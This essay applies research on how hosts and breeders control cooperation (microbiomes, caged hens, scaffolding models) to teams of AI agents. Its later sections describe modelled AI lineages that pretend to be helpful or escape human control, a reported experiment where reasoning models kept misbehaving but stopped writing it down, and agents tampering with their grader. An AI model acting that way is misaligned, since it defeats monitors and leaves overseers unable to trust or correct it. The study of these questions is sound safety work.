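A host can block behaviour that harms it directly. Some insects pass bacteria to their offspring through the eggs, and bacteria that move towards the sites of transmission can disrupt the host's development. A host that stops this movement benefits at once. Alternatively, a host can make transmission random, for example by setting aside a random sample of its bacteria early in development. Bacteria then gain nothing by outcompeting their neighbours and should eventually evolve to compete less. However, randomizing transmission burdens the host immediately,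 while the improvement comes only after its bacteria have evolved, perhaps in its distant descendants. Frank concludes that selection favours such control only if groups of hosts compete strongly enough on the same timescale.

A designer can plan for a delayed benefit, so this obstacle matters less for AI. A company may be unwilling to wait, but it does not need a long line of ancestors that happened to benefit.

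Hosts also choose which microbes to keep. Leaf-cutting ants grow fungus for food. Frank describes experiments in which ants given fungus from another colony sometimes chewed it to pieces, but never did this to their own. Excluding foreign strains keeps relatedness high inside the garden, which limits competition without policing.

In the human gut, relatedness is not enough to sustain cooperation between microbes and their host. *Host control and the evolution of cooperation in host microbiomes* (Sharp and Foster, 2022) models hosts and microbes that can each invest in helping the other. A human generation takes about 30 years and a bacterial one takes hours, so strains that spend energy on the host have many generations in which to lose to strains that don't. In the model, cooperation collapses under these conditions even when both sides would benefit from it, but it recovers if hosts can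 favour the more cooperative strains. The many bacterial generations then help the host, because the effects of its choices accumulate.

The host favours the strains it wants instead of making all strains equally successful, so this is not repression of competition in Frank's sense. *Spatial sensing as a strategy for public goods regulation by gut microbes* describes how the gut lining favours some strains by releasing nutrients that suit them and antimicrobials that harm others. An outsider can therefore get cooperation from members that are still competing hard.

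In Sharp and Foster's model, control fails if no new strains arrive. Every strain ends up cooperative, so the host gains nothing from a control system that takes resources to maintain. Hosts lose the system, and then cooperation disappears. A safety team that has found no problems for several years may face a similar argument for cutting its budget. Control also fails if microbes can keep the trait that the host checks while giving up the cooperation that used to go with it.

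Sharp and Foster looked for evidence in bacterial flagella, the whip-like structures that bacteria swim with. Flagella help bacteria persist in the gut, but also help them reach and penetrate its lining. Vertebrates have an immune receptor, TLR5, that detects the protein flagella are made of. Among 3,833 bacterial strains, those that live in animals had lost their flagella at a higher rate than those that live elsewhere. A larger dataset gave the same result. Something else about living in a host might explain the difference, but experiments show that swimming is useful there, so host control is a reasonable explanation.

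Bacteria might instead keep their flagella and change the part that TLR5 recognises. Across 1,535 strains of 11 species, Sharp and Foster found only one change at the four most important sites. Most changes in this region stop the flagellum from working. *Helicobacter pylori*, which causes stomach ulcers, has escaped detection, but it needed further mutations to swim. The receptor works as a control because the feature it detects is very hard to separate from the behaviour that matters.

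### Breeding whole groups

Poultry breeders are outside designers in the full sense, unlike hosts, which evolved. Laying hens in shared cages peck each other, sometimes to death, and farmers have traditionally trimmed their beaks to limit the damage. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) reports a breeding experiment, begun in 1982, in which each cage held the daughters of one father and Muir selected or rejected the whole family. Annual mortality fell from 68 percent in the second generation to 8.8 percent in the sixth.

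No hen could get ahead under this scheme by harming her cage mates, because the whole cage was selected or rejected together. The next generation was bred from the successful cages. A person imposed both equal success within groups and selection between them, which fair meiosis also combines.

The alternative was to breed from the best individual hens. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* (Muir, Bijma and Schinckel, 2013) describes breeders doing this with birds from the same original stock. Annual egg production fell, and more hens died of pecking and cannibalism. A hen can lay well in a shared cage partly because she bullies the others, and her daughters inherit the bullying. People controlled every hen's reproduction in both schemes, but breeding from the best individuals produced more violent hens, so Boudry and Friederich's argument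 that domestication produces docile animals needs a qualification.

The quail experiment tested whether it matters who shares a cage. Muir and colleagues selected birds for weight and kept them 16 to a cage, either with half-siblings or with birds from other families. Everything else was the same, including the statistical method for choosing parents. Weight rose by 1.30 grams per round of breeding in the family cages and 0.13 grams in the mixed ones. Mortality was 6.6 percent in the family cages and 8.5 percent in the mixed ones.

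Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, explain that relatedness matters so much because a good result from a cage of unrelated birds is weak evidence about any one bird's genes. In their formula, the accuracy of group selection depends on [(n − 1)r + 1]/n, where n is the number of birds in a cage and r is the relatedness of two cage mates. This quantity is the same as Frank's relatedness of a member to its whole group. It is 0.06 for 16 unrelated birds and 0.30 for 16 half-sisters.

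Low relatedness makes policing easier to evolve in Frank's model, but it makes group selection harder for a breeder. The same should hold for teams of AI agents. If every member runs on the same model with the same notes, the team's result is evidence about that combination, but the operator learns little from one good result about any of ten members who each have different notes.

An environment can also impose selection between groups without anyone intending it. *Individuality Through Ecology* summarises a model of this ecological scaffolding that Black, Bourrat and Rainey published in 2020. Cells grow on separate patches of food and die when the food runs out. From time to time, some cells disperse to empty patches. If dispersal comes late, fast-growing cells may have already used up their food and died, while a patch of slower cells still has many left to disperse. Slow growth then spreads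 even though no cell polices another. Rainey notes that people could build such conditions deliberately, which is roughly what Muir did with cages.

### After control ends

In the fixed-policing calculation, ending control leaves a group worse off than before. Beak trimming carries a milder version of this risk because it reduces injuries without changing the birds' tendency to peck. Ellen and colleagues expected European countries to ban trimming and warned that damage would then increase unless breeders changed the birds.

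Doulcier, Takacs and colleagues (2024) show in *Stability of ecologically scaffolded traits during evolutionary transitions in individuality* that control can also leave a lasting improvement. Each particle in their model (a cell, for example) either divides or leaves its patch. The trait is coordination, measured from 0 to 1. Fully coordinated particles always divide when alone and leave when others are present, which wastes no food.

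On patches with 100 units of food, selection can hold coordination at two levels, about 0.41 and 1. Particles with intermediate coordination do worse, with the lowest point near 0.66, so a population at 0.41 stays there. On patches with 20 units, only full coordination is stable. Doulcier and colleagues moved a population to the poor patches and later back to the rich ones. It stayed fully coordinated after the move back if it had spent long enough on the poor patches to get past the low point, but otherwise it could return to 0.41.

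The improvement lasts only if the new behaviour can sustain itself under the old conditions, even though it could not have evolved under them. In a simpler version of the model, each amount of food had a single best level of the trait, so the trait rose and fell with the amount of food. Doulcier and colleagues also found that the lasting effect tends to disappear when groups are large.

Some cooperative habits of AI agents might sustain themselves in this way. If every agent in a population hands over work in the same format, an agent that uses a different one will do badly, so the format could survive after the operator stops enforcing it. Fair sharing of a computing budget is less likely to last, because an agent that takes more than its share does well however many others are fair.

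Lo and Zhao reach a similar conclusion about AI in their model of its coevolution with humans. Each AI lineage has a heritable probability of helping humans, and helping reduces the lineage's own replication. Human control can make helpful lineages common, but once it ends, the population shifts towards the lineages that replicate best under the new conditions. Suppose helping reduces replication by 5 percent per AI generation and humans treat helpful and selfish instances alike. If one human generation spans 50 AI generations, the ratio of a lineage that always helps to a selfish one falls to about 8 percent of its starting value in that time.

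The decline can be much slower if humans still favour helpful instances to some extent. In simulations of three such cases, the average probability of helping was at least 0.87 throughout the first human generation after control ended, so someone who checked after 20 years would have concluded that the helpfulness was permanent. The long-run values were 0.48, 0.38 and 0.20, and the populations took 12 to 45 human generations, or at least three centuries, to come close to them.

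### What AI designers can do and see

Hosts and breeders can only change which variants leave descendants. An AI developer can also retrain a model, which changes the fixed-policing calculation. If competitiveness stays at 0.95 because nothing selects for more, policing at 0.9 keeps group success at 0.91 indefinitely, and ending the policing only returns group success to 0.05. Training can also lower competitiveness directly, but it could equally raise it. If developers reward agents individually in a policed environment, the agents may learn to evade the policing faster than they would have evolved to do so.

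AI designers also decide what counts as the group's success. A host's success is its number of offspring, but a breeder has to choose a measure and can choose the wrong one. Suppose ten hens in one cage lay 200 eggs each, while in another cage five hens have died and the five survivors lay 260 each. The first cage produced 2,000 eggs and the second 1,300, but a breeder who looked at eggs per surviving hen would choose the second. Muir and colleagues avoided this mistake in the quail experiment by recording a weight of zero for every bird that died. A developer who scores teams of agents on the quality of the tasks they finish makes the same mistake if the teams can abandon difficult tasks.

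AI designers' greatest weakness is that they see behaviour imperfectly. Few tests of an AI model resemble TLR5, which detects a protein that a bacterium can hardly swim without, because a model can usually change what a test measures without changing the rest of its behaviour. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment in which developers penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving but stopped writing it down.

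Harsher penalties can make this worse. Lo and Zhao compare four types of AI lineage under human control. A selfish type puts everything into its own replication, a helpful type gives up 10 percent to help humans, a pretender gives up 15 percent to look helpful, and an escaper gives up 20 percent to replicate where humans have no control. Evaluators misjudge selfish and helpful instances 10 percent of the time, and an instance they judge selfish loses part of its replication. The table gives each type's growth compared with an unpenalised selfish lineage.

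| Penalty | Selfish | Helpful | Pretender | Escaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

If the penalty is weak, the selfish type grows fastest. If it is very strong, the pretender does, because evaluators sometimes penalize helpful instances by mistake but never penalize pretenders. The helpful type grows fastest only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 percent. Reducing the evaluators' error rate to 5 percent removes the upper limit, so the helpful type outgrows the pretender even under a total penalty, though only by a growth rate of 0.855 to 0.85. The amounts by which helping and pretending slow growth here are illustrative, and nobody knows how much pretending would slow the growth of a real model. If pretending slows growth less than helping does, no penalty in this model makes the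 helpful type grow fastest.

### How much control humans need

The main part of Lo and Zhao's model concerns rewards instead of penalties. Occasionally, a failure hits every instance of a lineage at once, perhaps through a fault in the weights or hardware they share. The instances can then leave successors only if they are restored, and humans do much of the restoring. If humans mostly restore instances that helped them, helping works like insurance, because a lineage that helps grows somewhat more slowly in normal times but recovers better after a failure.

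When humans offer no other reward, selection favours this probability of helping:

p/k − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)h/(2s − 1)

Here p is the chance of a failure in each AI generation, and k is the fraction of its replication that an instance gives up by helping. The accuracy of human targeting, s, is the chance that humans restore a helpful instance, and they restore a selfish one with probability 1 − s. The lineage's ability to restore itself, as a fraction of humans' ability to restore it, is h. A negative result means that selection favours no helping.

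Suppose failures occur in 2 percent of generations and helping reduces fitness by 10 percent. If targeting is perfect and a lineage cannot restore itself, it evolves to help 20 percent of the time. At 95 percent accuracy this falls to about 15 percent, and below about 86 percent accuracy the lineage does not help at all. Even with perfect targeting, helping disappears once a lineage can do about a fifth of what humans do to restore it, so the incentive could vanish while AI systems were still far from fully independent.

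Population growth can also weaken the incentive, even if the AI systems themselves do not change. If humans can restore only a fixed number of instances, each instance's share of their help shrinks as the population grows. Lo and Zhao add that selection may favour too little helping for humans to survive. They describe these thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because the quantities are hard to estimate. Companies do nearly all the restoring of today's commercial models, so h is presumably small and accurate targeting is the more pressing requirement.

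Taking policing away from the members moves the free-rider problem to the controllers, because targeting takes effort and each controller is tempted to leave it to others. Lo and Zhao divide humans into those who check how AI systems behave before restoring them and those who restore them indiscriminately. If everyone benefits equally from helpful AI, people who check spend effort that the others save, so selection eliminates checking and then helpful behavior by the AI systems. If people who check keep some of the benefit for themselves, checking can survive, but only once enough people do it to make the AI systems more helpful.

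Genetic selection among humans is the least convincing part of this argument, because it would take many generations and people change their policies much faster. But the incentive doesn't depend on genes. A company that spends money on careful evaluation bears the whole cost, while its rivals and the public share the benefit. The model leaves out ways humans can deal with this, such as taxes that pay for a public inspectorate. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that more complex institutions could change the result.

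### From blocked rivalry to help

Even if a designer solves all these problems and no agent can gain at a teammate's expense, Frank's equation does not show that the agents will put their effort into helping the team. The equation has no term for helping, and a group reaches its maximum success of 1 when no member does any damage. Muir's hens, for example, stopped killing each other, which was a great improvement, but the mortality figures don't show that they helped each other.

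Helping evolves only if helpful members or their groups leave more successors, and equal shares do not ensure this. Suppose that in a team of twenty unrelated agents, helping reduces an agent's success by 2 percent, and the team's output would rise by 10 percent if everyone helped. A single helper raises the output, and therefore each agent's equal share, by 0.5 percent. The helper gains 0.5 percent but loses 2 percent, so helping does not spread.

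The result changes if the designer also spreads the loss from helping, so that every member of a team leaves the same number of successors however much it helped the others. A single helper then causes each member a 0.1 percent loss and a 0.5 percent gain, so teams with helpers grow faster and helping spreads. Fair meiosis works like this, because a gene that uses some of the mouse's energy to benefit the litter shares the loss with every other gene. A designer who divides a team's reward equally but lets each agent pay for its own computing time has spread the gain from helping but not the loss.

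Competing teams are also needed, and the neutral condition in Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment had none. Competition between groups can produce help in the full sense. In the scaffolding model by Black, Bourrat and Rainey, as Bourrat and colleagues describe it, selection can favour cells that never disperse themselves but help others in their patch to do so, because patches with such cells establish more new patches.

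Something similar may have happened in social insects. Frank describes Andrew Bourke's proposal that colony size affects how much workers invest in reproduction. A worker in a large colony has little chance of becoming queen, and many others can police her if she lays eggs. Selection therefore favours workers that invest less in reproduction and more in work, which makes the colony more productive and lets it grow larger still. Comparisons between species fit the proposal, since workers in large colonies tend to be more specialised and less able to reproduce. But the shift of effort itself was unproven, as it was in the egg-eating honeybees.

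Blocking rivalry might lead AI agents to help their team even without selection. A chromosome that cannot drive has no goal to pursue by other means, but an AI agent might. If an agent tries to maximise its own reward, and can now do so only by raising the team's reward, it may start to help at once, without any change in the population. People in companies with profit-sharing schemes sometimes do this. Without selection, though, blocked rivalry leads to help only if the agents have a suitable motive. An agent that was merely trained to follow its instructions has no such motive and will carry on as before.

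An agent with such a drive also need not redirect it into useful work. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 OpenAI evaluation in which about 1,200 agents devoted much of their activity to trying to understand, fool or tamper with the system that graded them. Equal shares do not discourage this, because a falsified team score benefits every member.
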